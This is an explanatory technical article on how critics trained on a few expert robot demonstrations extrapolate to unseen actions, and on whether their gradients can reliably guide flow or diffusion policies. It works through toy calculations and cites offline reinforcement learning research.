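# Critics learned from a few expert demonstrations, and whether their gradients can guide a different policy

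## Critics, proposal policies and the gap between their data

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function that scores a state, an action or a whole output by how well things are likely to go from there. Engineers often pair it with a policy, a second network that produces the actions. For example, when a robot arm has to push a charging plug into a socket, the policy receives camera images and joint angles and proposes a movement, which varies slightly each time the policy runs on the same input. The critic scores each proposal. The robot then executes the proposal with the highest score, or first shifts a proposal in the direction that raises its score. Suppose the critic was trained only on twenty recordings of a human operator inserting the plug successfully. The recordings contain no failed insertions and never show the operator trying two different movements from the same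 position. The critic has to score the policy's movements, and hardly any of them match a recorded one.

In *RetraQ*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a real version of this task with a two-armed robot whose policy succeeded in 55% of trials. They reset the robot to a few critical moments before insertion and let the policy propose again. At the joints they measured, the new movement typically differed from the policy's reference prediction by 0.024 radians, or about 1.4 degrees. A rotation of that size moves a gripper half a metre from the joint by about 12 millimetres. An error of just one millimetre can make connectors fail consistently, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019). Later movements can correct part of the deviation, but only 29% of the 103 resampled movements led to a successful insertion, so a critic that could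 identify those would be useful.

### Values, and how a critic learns them

A state, written s, is everything the policy receives about the situation. An action, a, is what the policy commands next. On Liu and colleagues' robot an action covers one second of movement: 30 time steps for 16 coordinates, so 480 numbers. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. After each action comes a reward, and the simplest choice here is 1 at the moment of a successful insertion and 0 otherwise. The return adds up the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

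r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is just below 1. With γ = 0.99 per time step, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 now, and one 30 steps away is worth 0.74.

V(s) is the expected return from following a given policy from state s. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following that policy. Both depend on the policy, so a critic fitted to demonstrations estimates the expected return if the expert carries on. The expert may rescue a tilted plug from which the robot's own policy would never recover.

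Engineers have two standard ways to fit such a function. Regression on returns computes the return that followed each step of a recorded run and trains the network to predict it. Temporal-difference learning instead fits Q(s,a) to r + γQ(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate one step later. Over many updates, the value of a success spreads backwards from the last step to earlier ones. But the next action a′ usually comes from the policy, and if the data contains nothing like it, the critic is trained on its own unsupported estimate. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng et al., 2026) uses implicit Q-learning, a variant that avoids this by building its targets from recorded actions alone.

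Neither method adds information that the recordings lack. In twenty successes, every return is positive, and its size depends only on how much time the operator still needed. Liu and colleagues plot their critic's values for a successful run. After a warm-up on demonstrations, the critic gave high values to the early part of the run, long before the plug was near the socket. Once it had trained on the robot's own attempts, the high values moved to the insertion. This is a single run, but it is what one would expect from a critic that has seen no failures.

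### Three distributions

It helps to distinguish three distributions. The demonstrations are the states and actions the expert produced. The critic's training data may be only those demonstrations, or may include much more. The candidates are what the proposal policy generates in the states it reaches when it runs.

In the plug example the demonstrations are also the critic's training data, but a critic can be trained on other data. Liu and colleagues trained one critic for their robot on 270 trials from a handful of critical moments, with deliberately varied movements, and about a third of the trials succeeded. Their proposal policy began as π0.5, a general-purpose robot model, which they then adapted to the plug task by behaviour cloning (supervised training to reproduce demonstrated actions).

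A candidate can therefore be typical of the policy's training data and still be unlike anything in the critic's. Suppose that half of the policy's training runs bring the plug in from the left, while all twenty of the critic's runs bring it in from the right. An approach from the left is then one of the policy's most likely outputs, but the critic's score for it is extrapolation, which means that the input lies outside the network's training support (the region its data cover). Checking how typical the candidate is under the policy would not reveal the problem, because that check compares it with the policy's data instead of the critic's.

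The gap remains even when both networks learn from the same twenty runs. At any moment of the task, these runs supply about twenty examples of a 480-coordinate action, each from a slightly different state. The policy's samples fall between and around these examples. Liu and colleagues point out that an ordinary run records one action per state, so it does not show how a slightly different action would have fared.

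The mismatch can lie in the state or in the action. In state shift, the robot reaches a state the critic's data do not cover, such as when the plug has tilted in the gripper after touching the rim of the socket. Both V(s) and Q(s,a) must extrapolate there, even if the proposed movement is what an expert would do. In action shift, the robot is in a state from the demonstrations, but the proposed movement differs from the recorded one. Q(s,a) must then extrapolate, while V(s) is unaffected because it does not take the action as input.

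If state shift adds the same error to the score of every candidate action in a state, the ranking of the candidates and the direction in which the score rises stay the same. Both can change if the error varies with the action. State shift does more harm when someone compares scores across states, for instance to decide whether a run is going well.

The design of the critic can also convert action shift into state shift. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (Luo, Xu and Ma, 2019) learns a value function V together with a model that predicts the next state, and chooses the action whose predicted next state has the highest value. V takes only a state as input, so an unusual action reaches it as an unusual predicted state.

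### Why a cloned policy leaves the demonstrated states

State shift can be substantial even when the policy is a clone of the expert, as Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, but a policy's actions determine its own next inputs. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has fewer relevant examples, so it makes larger errors and drifts further. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, the extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε, compared with Tε if the errors stayed isolated.

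An example from Kääriäinen (2006), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, allows exact numbers. A predictor learns to continue a sequence from the previous correct output, but in use it has to work from its own previous output. One error then makes the following outputs wrong as well, until another error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

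T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

At an error rate of 1% per step, a policy makes about 0.5 mistakes in ten steps and about 29 in a hundred. If errors did not lead to further errors, the figures would be 0.1 and 1.

For robots, the error can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell's bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits words or chess moves, but a policy with continuous actions practically never matches the expert exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which disturbances die out quickly and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in execution that is exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its error on the expert's data. The proof covers every algorithm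 that learns from expert data alone, including offline reinforcement learning, so adding a critic fitted to the same demonstrations does not by itself avoid the problem.

The proof does not cover every case. Plain cloning works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. Policies with richer randomness, such as diffusion policies, did better in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, and executing several actions per decision improved them further. How fast errors grow also depends on the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates the error on the expert's states from the error along the learner's own trajectory, and treats the relation between them as a question of stability, meaning how sensitive the system is to small disturbances.

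Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger, is to run the learned policy, have the expert supply the correct action for the states the policy reached, add these examples to the dataset, and retrain the policy. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes this as a standard method. It also mentions a common argument for long action sequences, that fewer decisions leave fewer occasions to drift. A ten-second run at 30 commands per second contains 300 commands, but only ten decisions if the robot executes one second of commands per decision.

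Luo and colleagues noted that the distribution shift that degrades a cloned policy also produces false values in a value function learned from demonstrations. The critic's scores would be most useful in states where the policy has already gone slightly wrong, but a competent operator's recordings contain few such states.

### Scoring candidates and steering them

Engineers can use a critic to choose among candidates or to change them. In best-of-N, the policy draws N candidates and the robot executes the one with the highest score. Gradient guidance uses the critic gradient ∇ₐQ(s,a), the derivative of the score with respect to the action, and moves the candidate along it:

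a_new = a + η∇ₐQ(s,a),

where η sets the length of the step.

Best-of-N needs the critic to rank actions correctly, and it returns only actions that the policy itself produced. Gradient guidance also needs the critic's slope to be right, which demonstrations with one action per state leave partly undetermined, and it can create actions that the policy would never have produced. Its attraction is that it can take less computation. Zhou and colleagues note that sampling can become prohibitively compute-intensive when actions have many dimensions, whereas one gradient computation gives a direction in all 480 coordinates.

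Many current robot policies, including π0.5, are flow policies, and a critic's gradient can adjust the action while such a policy is still generating it. A flow policy starts from a list of random numbers of the same length as the action. A network, the velocity field v(s,x,t), takes the state s, the current list x and a time t that runs from 0 to 1, and outputs a direction of change. The policy moves x a short way in that direction, advances t and repeats. Liu and colleagues' robot does this ten times per action. Each update is called a denoising step, the intermediate lists are noisy actions, and the list at t = 1 is the denoised action, which the robot can execute. Different starting noise leads to different actions, which is how the policy produces varied candidates.

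Training fits the velocity field v(s,x,t) to a − z, the displacement from random noise z to a demonstrated action a, at points x = (1 − t)z + ta on the straight line between them. Diffusion policies also turn noise into an action over several steps, but they learn to undo a process that gradually adds noise to the data.

Noisy actions are another kind of input unfamiliar to the critic. It was trained on executed movements, and a half-denoised list of joint commands may not correspond to any valid movement. Zhou and colleagues warn that the critic's gradient can be unreliable there. They instead estimate the finished action with one long step, x + (1 − t)v(s,x,t), and take the gradient at that estimate. *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does the same. If a coordinate is 0.2 at t = 0.4 and its velocity is 0.5, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

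### Four views on guidance

Researchers have proposed different ways to guide a policy with a critic whose data do not cover the candidate actions. Liu and colleagues keep the guided action on the support of the policy's training data by using only the part of the critic gradient that runs along this region and pulling the result back onto it. Zhou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both start from actions proposed by a flow policy trained on demonstrations, then follow the full critic gradient a short way. Luo and colleagues train the value function so that, away from the demonstrated states, its values fall with distance and its slope leads back to those states. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds robots' own imperfect runs to the critic's training data, because a model of task progress learned from successes alone can score a setback as progress.

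## What demonstrations leave undetermined about a critic

All four views respond to the same limitation: demonstrations determine very little about a critic's gradient. Some elementary calculus shows why.

### States the expert never visits

Demonstrations define an expert's policy, and therefore its value function, only in the states the expert visits. Luo and colleagues use the example of a grid on which a walker has to reach a goal square and each step gives a reward of −1. An expert takes a direct route and never enters the top or bottom rows. Two experts could take this same route but behave differently in a top-row square eight steps from the goal. One would walk straight to the goal, giving the square a value of −8, while the other would pace back and forth until a 50-step limit, giving it a value of −50. Their demonstrations would be identical, so no number of them would reveal which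 value is right.

Q is also ambiguous at states the expert visits. If an unrecorded action would tilt the plug in a way the operator never allowed, that action's value depends on what the operator would have done next, which the demonstrations don't show.

A critic could instead estimate the value under the best possible policy. The task defines this value in every state, but the demonstrations contain little evidence about it. If the expert is optimal, they show that no other action in a visited state is better than the expert's. They don't show whether a worse action would delay the task by one time step or make it fail.

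### Two critics that agree on the data

Suppose the data included many actions in the same state, and the critic were exactly right about all of them. Liu and colleagues show that the critic's gradient is still partly undetermined if these actions lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the action space. For example, an operator might vary how fast they push in a plug but always keep it aligned with the socket. Changing the speed moves the action along the surface, in a tangent direction, while misaligning the plug moves it off the surface, in a normal direction.

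To keep the arithmetic simple, let an action consist of two numbers, speed u and misalignment v, both measured relative to some typical insertion. All recorded actions have v = 0. Liu and colleagues compare two critics:

Q₁ = u + 0.75v

Q₂ = u − 0.75v

On the data, both critics equal u. They also have the same slope in the u direction. This is true of any two critics that agree on the surface, because their difference is zero everywhere on it and so cannot change in a tangent direction. But in the v direction, their slopes are 0.75 and −0.75. Any other slope would fit the data too, because a term proportional to v is zero for every recorded action. The same argument works on a curved surface, with v replaced by the displacement from the nearest point on it.

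Suppose the true return is u − 5v², so speed raises the return and misalignment in either direction lowers it. The gradient of Q₁ is (1, 0.75). Starting from (0, 0), a step with η = 0.4 leads to (0.4, 0.3). There the critic predicts 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.625, but the true return is 0.4 − 5 × 0.3² = −0.05, which is lower than the return of 0 at the starting point. The same step with Q₂ leads to (0.4, −0.3), where the predicted and true returns are the same as for Q₁. Without the normal part of the gradient, the step ends at (0.4, 0), where the predicted and true returns are both 0.4.

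A shorter step along the full gradient, with η = 0.1, would have raised the true return by 0.07, because the penalty for misalignment grows with the square of v. If the true return were instead u + 0.75v, the long step would have gained 0.625 and the tangent step only 0.4. The data fit both possibilities equally well, so dropping the normal part is a precaution that can reduce the gain.

Best-of-N can fail in the same way when the candidates lie off the surface. Q₁ ranks the action (0.1, 0.3) above (0.3, 0), scoring them 0.325 and 0.3, but their true returns are −0.35 and 0.3.

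The argument is older than its use in robotics. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved it for classifiers in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, out of concern that a bank could disguise how it decides on loans. In their example, an applicant's taxes are always 40% of income. A model with weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes then gives every applicant the same score as a model with weights of 0.9, 400.1 and −1000. They also trained neural networks to keep the same outputs while their gradients matched a chosen target, and this carried over to test data. Because they produced those gradients on purpose, the experiment shows what data permit, which may be much worse than what ordinary training produces. But the room for error is large when actions have many dimensions. If recorded actions had 480 coordinates but varied in only ten directions, the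 data would not determine the critic's slope in the other 470.

Real recordings scatter a little around any such surface, which constrains the normal slope somewhat. Liu and colleagues calculate that if every recorded action lies within δ of the surface, two critics can agree to within ε on all the data while their normal slopes differ by ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the slopes can differ by 1. For an operator ten times as precise (δ = 0.001), they can differ by 10, so more consistent demonstrations constrain the normal slope less. The tangent slope is not guaranteed to be right either, because the proof assumes exact agreement on a whole patch of the surface and real data consist of separate points.

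### One action per state

In practice, the expert almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the surface of recorded actions for each state is usually a single point. Because a point has no tangent directions, the data determine nothing about the action gradient.

To derive this, write a_D(s) for the recorded action in state s and y(s) for the training target. Luo and colleagues point out that the critic Q(s,a) = y(s) fits every target even though its output does not depend on the action. Its action gradient is zero everywhere. More generally, the critic

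Q(s,a) = y(s) + w(s)·(a − a_D(s))

fits every target for any choice of w(s), because the second term is zero at each recorded action. Its action gradient is w(s), so the gradient can be anything at all.

*ABI* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for temporal-difference learning. If the targets use recorded next actions, training evaluates the critic only at recorded state-action pairs, so an extra term that is zero at those pairs does not change the training loss. The proof already assumes unlimited data from the same source, so more runs from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state would not solve the problem.

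A trained network will usually have some action gradient anyway, but that gradient comes from comparisons between different states, which can mislead. Let s be the plug's sideways offset in millimetres, and suppose the operator always corrects it fully, so a = −s. Larger offsets take longer to correct, so let the target be y = 1 − 0.1s². Since a² = s² in every recording, the critic 1 − 0.1a² fits the data as well as 1 − 0.1s² does. But it gives large corrections low values, when the low values are actually due to the large offsets that required them. At an offset of 2 mm, the operator's action is −2 and the slope of 1 − 0.1a² is +0.4, which favours a smaller correction. A gradient step with η = 3 changes the action to −0.8 and leaves the plug 1.2 mm off.

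The recordings do determine how the value changes when state and action vary together. Here that change is ∂Q/∂s − ∂Q/∂a, which equals −0.4 at this point. It comes entirely from the state in the critic 1 − 0.1s² and entirely from the action in 1 − 0.1a². In a real network, the split depends on the architecture and training.

Human operators are not perfectly consistent, but a network that treats nearby states as the same state can learn only a little by comparing their actions across twenty runs. Even if the twenty states at some moment were identical, the twenty actions would provide only nineteen independent differences from which to estimate a slope in 480 coordinates, leaving at least 461 directions undetermined.

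Demonstrations determine even less about a critic when they all succeed. If the label is whether the run succeeded, every target is 1 and a constant critic fits perfectly. Any slope the network has is then an accident of how it was initialised and trained. If the label is progress, the fraction of the run completed, it rises from 0 to 1 in every run regardless of how well the operator moves, and the critic can predict it from the state alone.

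Time remaining is a little more informative because, of two runs that pass through similar states, the faster one has the higher target. This comparison could teach a critic which movements are faster. But no recording contains a movement that was too fast, so nothing in the data counteracts a preference for speed. Luo and colleagues' reward of −1 per step has the same problem. A failed run would receive the lowest possible return, but they kept only successful runs, so the slowest success has the lowest return in the data.

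### Small value errors can hide large slope errors

Suppose now that the data cover a whole range of actions and that the critic is accurate to within 0.01 throughout. Its slope can still be badly wrong. Consider an error of the form

e·sin(a/e²), with e = 0.01.

Suppose a critic's value for action a is off by e sin(a/e²), with e = 0.01. The value error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope is cos(a/e²)/e, which reaches 100. If the true return is −a, its slope at a = 0 is −1, but the critic's slope there is 99, which has the wrong sign. Halving e halves the largest value error and doubles the largest slope error. Yao and colleagues use a similar sine wave to show that no bound on the value error alone can guarantee the sign of the slope.

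That ripple repeats every 0.0006 units of a, which may be too jagged for a network to learn. But where the true slope is shallow, a much smoother error can reverse its sign. If the return changes by 0.1 per unit of action, an error of at most 0.01 that repeats every 0.6 units is enough. The critic gradient on Liu and colleagues' robot had a median length of only 0.0155, so shallow slopes do occur.

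Standard training does not correct this, because it penalises errors in value but not errors in slope. Na and Lee (2026) show the consequences in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* with a single-state toy task. Actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is 1 in a narrow band around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. A critic trained the usual way had irregular bumps across the range, which made its slopes noisy. Inserting a plug is similar because success also depends on a narrow tolerance. A more basic difficulty is that the toy task's exact value function is flat everywhere except at the edges of the band, where it jumps, so even a perfect critic would give no direction in which to move an action outside the band.

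*How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) studies policies trained by following the critic's gradient. It proves that the error in the policy's update is at most the average slope error at the policy's own actions, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by a constant that depends on the policy. With γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The bound does not include the value error.

### Assumptions that would determine the gradient

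Smoothness is the most common assumption. Yao and colleagues show that if the value error is at most ε around an action, and the slope of that error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the slope error is at most √(2Lε). A steeper error could not level off before exceeding ε. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the slope error is at most 0.2. But the value error must stay within ε up to a distance of √(2ε/L), here 0.1, in every direction from the action, and demonstrations with one action per state do not provide accurate values throughout that region.

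Yao and colleagues also derive a safe step length. The true return rises if the step is shorter than 2(g − h)/K, where g is the length of the critic gradient, h is its error and K limits how fast the true slope changes. In the example of speed and misalignment, g = 1.25, h = 0.75 and K = 10, so any step shorter than 0.1 is guaranteed to improve the return. The return actually stays above its starting value for steps up to 0.44. The bound is hard to use in practice because the demonstrations do not determine h.

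Averaging the return over small random variations of the action makes it smooth, even when only a narrow band of actions succeeds. Suppose the band in the toy task runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the executed action varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 0.2. Moving the intended action from 0.3 to 0.4 then raises the chance of success from 12% to 17%, although the exact value function is zero at both points. Na and Lee build this kind of averaging into the critic's training targets. The averaging gives a usable slope only if the critic has learned which of the varied actions succeed.

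Knowing the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the state, can completely resolve the ambiguity in simple cases. In the plug example, the recordings show that an offset s has a value of 1 − 0.1s². If we also know that an action a changes the offset to s + a, then, ignoring discounting, the action leads to a state worth 1 − 0.1(s + a)². This value is highest at a = −s, the full correction, and its slope points there from either side. This works because the recordings include a range of offsets, so they cover the states that the wrong actions lead to. They would not cover a plug that has tilted in a way the operator never allowed, so the value of that state would again be undefined.

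A dynamics model learned from the same demonstrations may not help. In the recordings the next offset is always 0, so a model can fit them perfectly by predicting 0 regardless of the action. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes the same degenerate solution for models that predict the next observation from the current one and an inferred action. Luo and colleagues avoid it in tasks where the goal varies, such as pushing a box to a randomly chosen spot. In these tasks, the same position of arm and box can occur with different actions, so a dynamics model that does not receive the goal, like theirs, has to use the action to predict what happens next. A critic that does receive the goal can still fit every target without using the action.

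A dense reward, given for every movement, provides slope information directly. If the reward for each correction were −(s + a)², its slope would be −2(s + a), which can be computed for any action without demonstrations. D'Oro and Jaśkowski assume a known, differentiable reward and combine it with a learned dynamics model to train the critic's slopes. But the reward's slope covers only immediate effects, and later effects still depend on the value of the next state. A reward given only for success, by contrast, has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

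A different assumption concerns the expert. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) treats demonstrated actions as evidence of preference. If the expert chooses actions with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α), then

Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + c(s),

where π is the expert's policy, α measures how random its choices are, and c(s) is an unknown number for each state. The action gradient of Q is then α times the gradient of the log-probability, which a diffusion policy can learn from demonstrations without any outcome labels. This ranks the actions within a state but cannot compare states. It also requires enough variation in the expert's actions to estimate their probabilities, and an expert whose habits really do reflect what works. The resulting gradient points towards the actions the expert takes most often, which a policy cloned from the same recordings already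 favours.

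## How learned value functions extrapolate in practice

Demonstrations don't determine a critic's score for an unseen action, but a trained network still outputs one. That score can introduce errors during training, before anyone uses the critic to guide a policy, because temporal-difference learning builds its training targets from the critic's own scores.

### Errors that feed back into training

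*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset without trying new actions, now called offline reinforcement learning. It tested DDPG, which trains a critic and a policy together. The critic's targets use the current policy's choice of next action, even if the dataset contains nothing like it. The policy learns to output the actions the critic scores highest, so it drifts towards actions the critic overestimates. Those overestimates then enter the targets for recorded actions.

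Small errors in the critic add up over a long task. Suppose that in every state the policy's action is as good as the recorded one, but the critic scores it 0.01 higher. The score of each recorded action is then too high by e, where e = γ(e + 0.01). With γ = 0.99, e is 0.99, about the value of a successful insertion.

In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of DDPG at the same time on the same growing record of experience, but only one copy chose the actions that went into it. The other copy performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the active copy stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues' explanation is that when the active copy overestimates an action, it tries that action, and the disappointing result enters the data and corrects the estimate. The passive copy can't test its own overestimates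 this way, so they can persist indefinitely.

The values were still highly unstable with more varied data from a million steps of deliberately noisy behaviour. With a million steps from a trained expert, the policy soon switched from the expert's actions to others with inflated values, the values diverged and the policy failed to learn. For comparison, twenty ten-second demonstrations at 30 commands per second contain 6,000 steps.

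Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ, which restricts the actions the critic has to score. A generative model proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, a second network can shift each one by a limited amount, and the critic picks the best. BCQ matched or beat the policy that had produced the data in all of their tests, although plain behaviour cloning did best on pure expert data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), however, found that on data from a single policy, even the offline algorithms then available failed to outperform that policy.

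Feedback through the targets explains how errors accumulate, but not why the estimates can grow without limit. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this growth to generalisation, because raising the score of a recorded action also raises the scores of others. For example, suppose a critic has a single weight w and scores actions a between −1 and 1 as Q = wa. The only recorded action is 0.5, the reward is always 0 and the state never changes, so the true value is 0. If w starts at 1, the critic predicts 0.5 for the recorded action. The highest-scoring action is 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Training raises w to close the gap, but each increase of 0.1 in w raises the prediction by only 0.05 and the target by 0.099, so the gap widens and w keeps growing.

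Yue and colleagues derive a similar condition for neural networks. In one run, they used the growth between training steps 450 and 500 to correctly predict that the network would collapse at step 605. They also found that the best-scoring actions always moved to the border of the allowed range. Their analysis leaves out two common safeguards, constraints on the policy and slowly updated target networks, so practical algorithms may diverge less readily.

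### Training on recorded actions alone

Computing the targets with the recorded next action instead of the policy's choice keeps unseen actions out of them. The critic then learns the value of the policy that produced the data, including its mistakes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which instead approximates the value of the best actions in the data, also without evaluating unseen actions.

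IQL trains a second network, V(s), with an asymmetric loss. If u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for a recorded action a, the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. With τ = 0.9, the loss for underestimating Q is nine times the loss for overestimating it by the same amount. The value of V that minimises the average loss is called the τ-expectile. If half of the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and the other half 1, an ordinary squared loss gives V = 0.5, while τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The target for Q(s,a) is r + γV(s′). Because Q averages over the possible next states before the asymmetric loss gives higher values more weight, a lucky outcome of a mediocre action does not count as evidence of a better action.

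IQL works well when the data contain both good and bad actions. In a small maze with one optimal run and 99 random ones, IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones, while the values of the average recorded behaviour faded much too quickly with distance from the goal. On six larger maze tasks, most of which required combining parts of different runs, IQL scored a total of 378, compared with 125 for a method that improves on the recorded policy only once. IQL critics are still used, for example in *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which gives 0.7 as the typical τ.

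IQL loses most of this advantage when the demonstrations contain only one action per state. The expectile of a single value is that value, whatever τ is, so IQL estimates how well the expert would do. A real network also pools similar states, which gives τ some effect, but a higher estimate may then partly reflect an easier state rather than a better action.

IQL's losses also contain no term for unseen actions. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid unseen actions when training the policy too. The policy clones recorded actions, with more weight on those where Q exceeds V, so this training never uses the critic's score for a new action. But the critic can also be used with other policy training methods. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) mentions one that raises Q directly while a cloning term keeps the policy near the data. That method and Zhou and colleagues'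 guidance of flow policies both follow the critic's gradient at the policy's own actions. Keeping unseen actions out of the targets prevents errors at those actions from spreading through training, but it does not make the gradient there correct.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that the problem can remain large even when critics learn only from recorded actions, with the recorded next action in the targets. A search for the highest-scoring action in each state found actions near the edge of the allowed range. On one Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the greatest possible length, while the highest-scoring actions averaged 95%. On three other datasets, the figure rose from between 81% and 84% to at least 98%. Because the search covered the whole range of actions, it indicates where a long climb along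 the gradient might end, but a short step from a good action could still help.

### Does the score grow or level off?

Many critics are ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained such networks on simple functions and examined their outputs outside the range of the training data. Along lines leading away from the origin, the outputs became nearly linear almost immediately, with a straight line explaining more than 99% of their variation. They also proved that the slope along such a line approaches a constant for two-layer networks of unlimited width.

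If a critic behaves like this, its gradient continues the trend at the edge of the data without fading with distance, whether or not the true return follows that trend. For example, if the critic has learned to assign higher values to faster insertions, repeated gradient steps would keep increasing the speed until something else limited it, even if the plug would jam.

Xu and colleagues also found that the networks extrapolated correctly when the true function was linear and the training inputs covered all directions around the origin. Errors were much larger when one input coordinate had the same value in every training example. The recordings with perfectly aligned plugs have this defect, because their misalignment v is always 0.

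*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different pattern. In tests of image and text networks on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise or photographs replaced by sketches, the outputs moved closer to a constant as the inputs got further from the training data. This constant was roughly the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For a critic trained with squared error, that would be the average training target. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the networks' fixed bias terms increasingly determined the output.

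A critic that levels off in this way has almost no gradient far from its data, so guidance would do little there. Closer to the data, the gradient can still mislead. For example, if the average target is 0.7 and a recorded action has a value of 0.4, the score drifts up towards 0.7 as the action becomes less familiar. The gradient then points away from the data, however good or bad the new action would be. Near a recorded action with a value of 0.9, the score would instead fall towards 0.7, and the gradient would point back towards the data.

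Predictions that drift towards the training average on unfamiliar inputs are cautious only if that average is low. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for choosing the right image class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for choosing any class was −3.5, so the networks abstained more often on unfamiliar images. That caution depended on training examples of wrong choices. If a critic's data contain only successful demonstrations, each labelled 1, the average is 1, so a movement that would break the connector would receive the same score as a successful insertion.

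The two findings involve different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs outwards along straight lines, which made the inputs steadily larger. Noise or a different drawing style changes an image without scaling it up, and the changed image may no longer activate the features that the network learned. A single critic could show both patterns, with its score growing in some directions and levelling off in others.

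Growth is the greater concern because gradient guidance follows the directions in which the score rises. Kang and colleagues note that the pattern they found failed for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. People often make these inputs by following the network's gradient, much as guidance does. Kang and colleagues also left Q-learning to future work, so their results are weaker evidence about critics than about image classifiers.

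### Interpolating between recorded actions

Distance from the data alone may be a poor guide to a critic's accuracy. In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) found that an input's position relative to the data as a whole also matters. They trained critics for a walker on a line from −10 to 10, where each action moved it by up to one unit and rewards increased towards the goal at 10. Errors were low inside the convex hull of the data (all weighted averages of recorded state-action pairs) and just outside it, but tended to be larger further away.

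Li and colleagues support this with a bound for very wide networks. If d is the distance from an input x to the nearest recorded input x₀, then

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C(√(md) + 2d),

where m is the smaller of the two inputs' lengths and C is a constant. This limits how much the critic's output can change near the data, so if the critic is accurate at x₀ and the true value changes slowly, it will also be fairly accurate at x.

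However, the same bound allows steeper slopes as the action approaches the recorded one, even though it limits the change in score more tightly. With C = m = 1, the score can change by up to 0.12 over a distance of 0.01, an average slope of 12, and by up to 0.0102 over a distance of 0.0001, an average slope of 102.

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, extend the region they consider safe for extrapolation to a neighbourhood around the convex hull of the recorded data. They train the critic to give unseen actions in this region values similar to those of nearby recorded actions, and report more accurate values and better policies on standard benchmarks. Where only one recorded action is nearby, though, this training flattens the values around it, which makes them more stable but gives a policy less of a gradient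 to follow.

A handful of demonstrations also produces a thin hull. The hull of twenty recorded actions has at most 19 dimensions, so at any moment of the plug task, almost every 480-coordinate candidate lies outside it. Pooling actions from the whole task would enlarge the hull by mixing unrelated movements, such as reaching for the plug and pushing it in. Even within one moment, the average of two good actions can be bad. If some runs pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average may hit it. Li and colleagues' walker had no such obstacle, so its low errors inside the hull may not carry over to tasks with separate routes.

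### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation is a common way to limit how much a critic's value estimates grow away from the data. For each input, it shifts and rescales a hidden layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, so an extreme action no longer sends extreme numbers to the next layer. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* that if normalisation keeps the length of the last hidden layer's output at or below 1, then |Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖ for every action, recorded or not, where w contains the final layer's weights.

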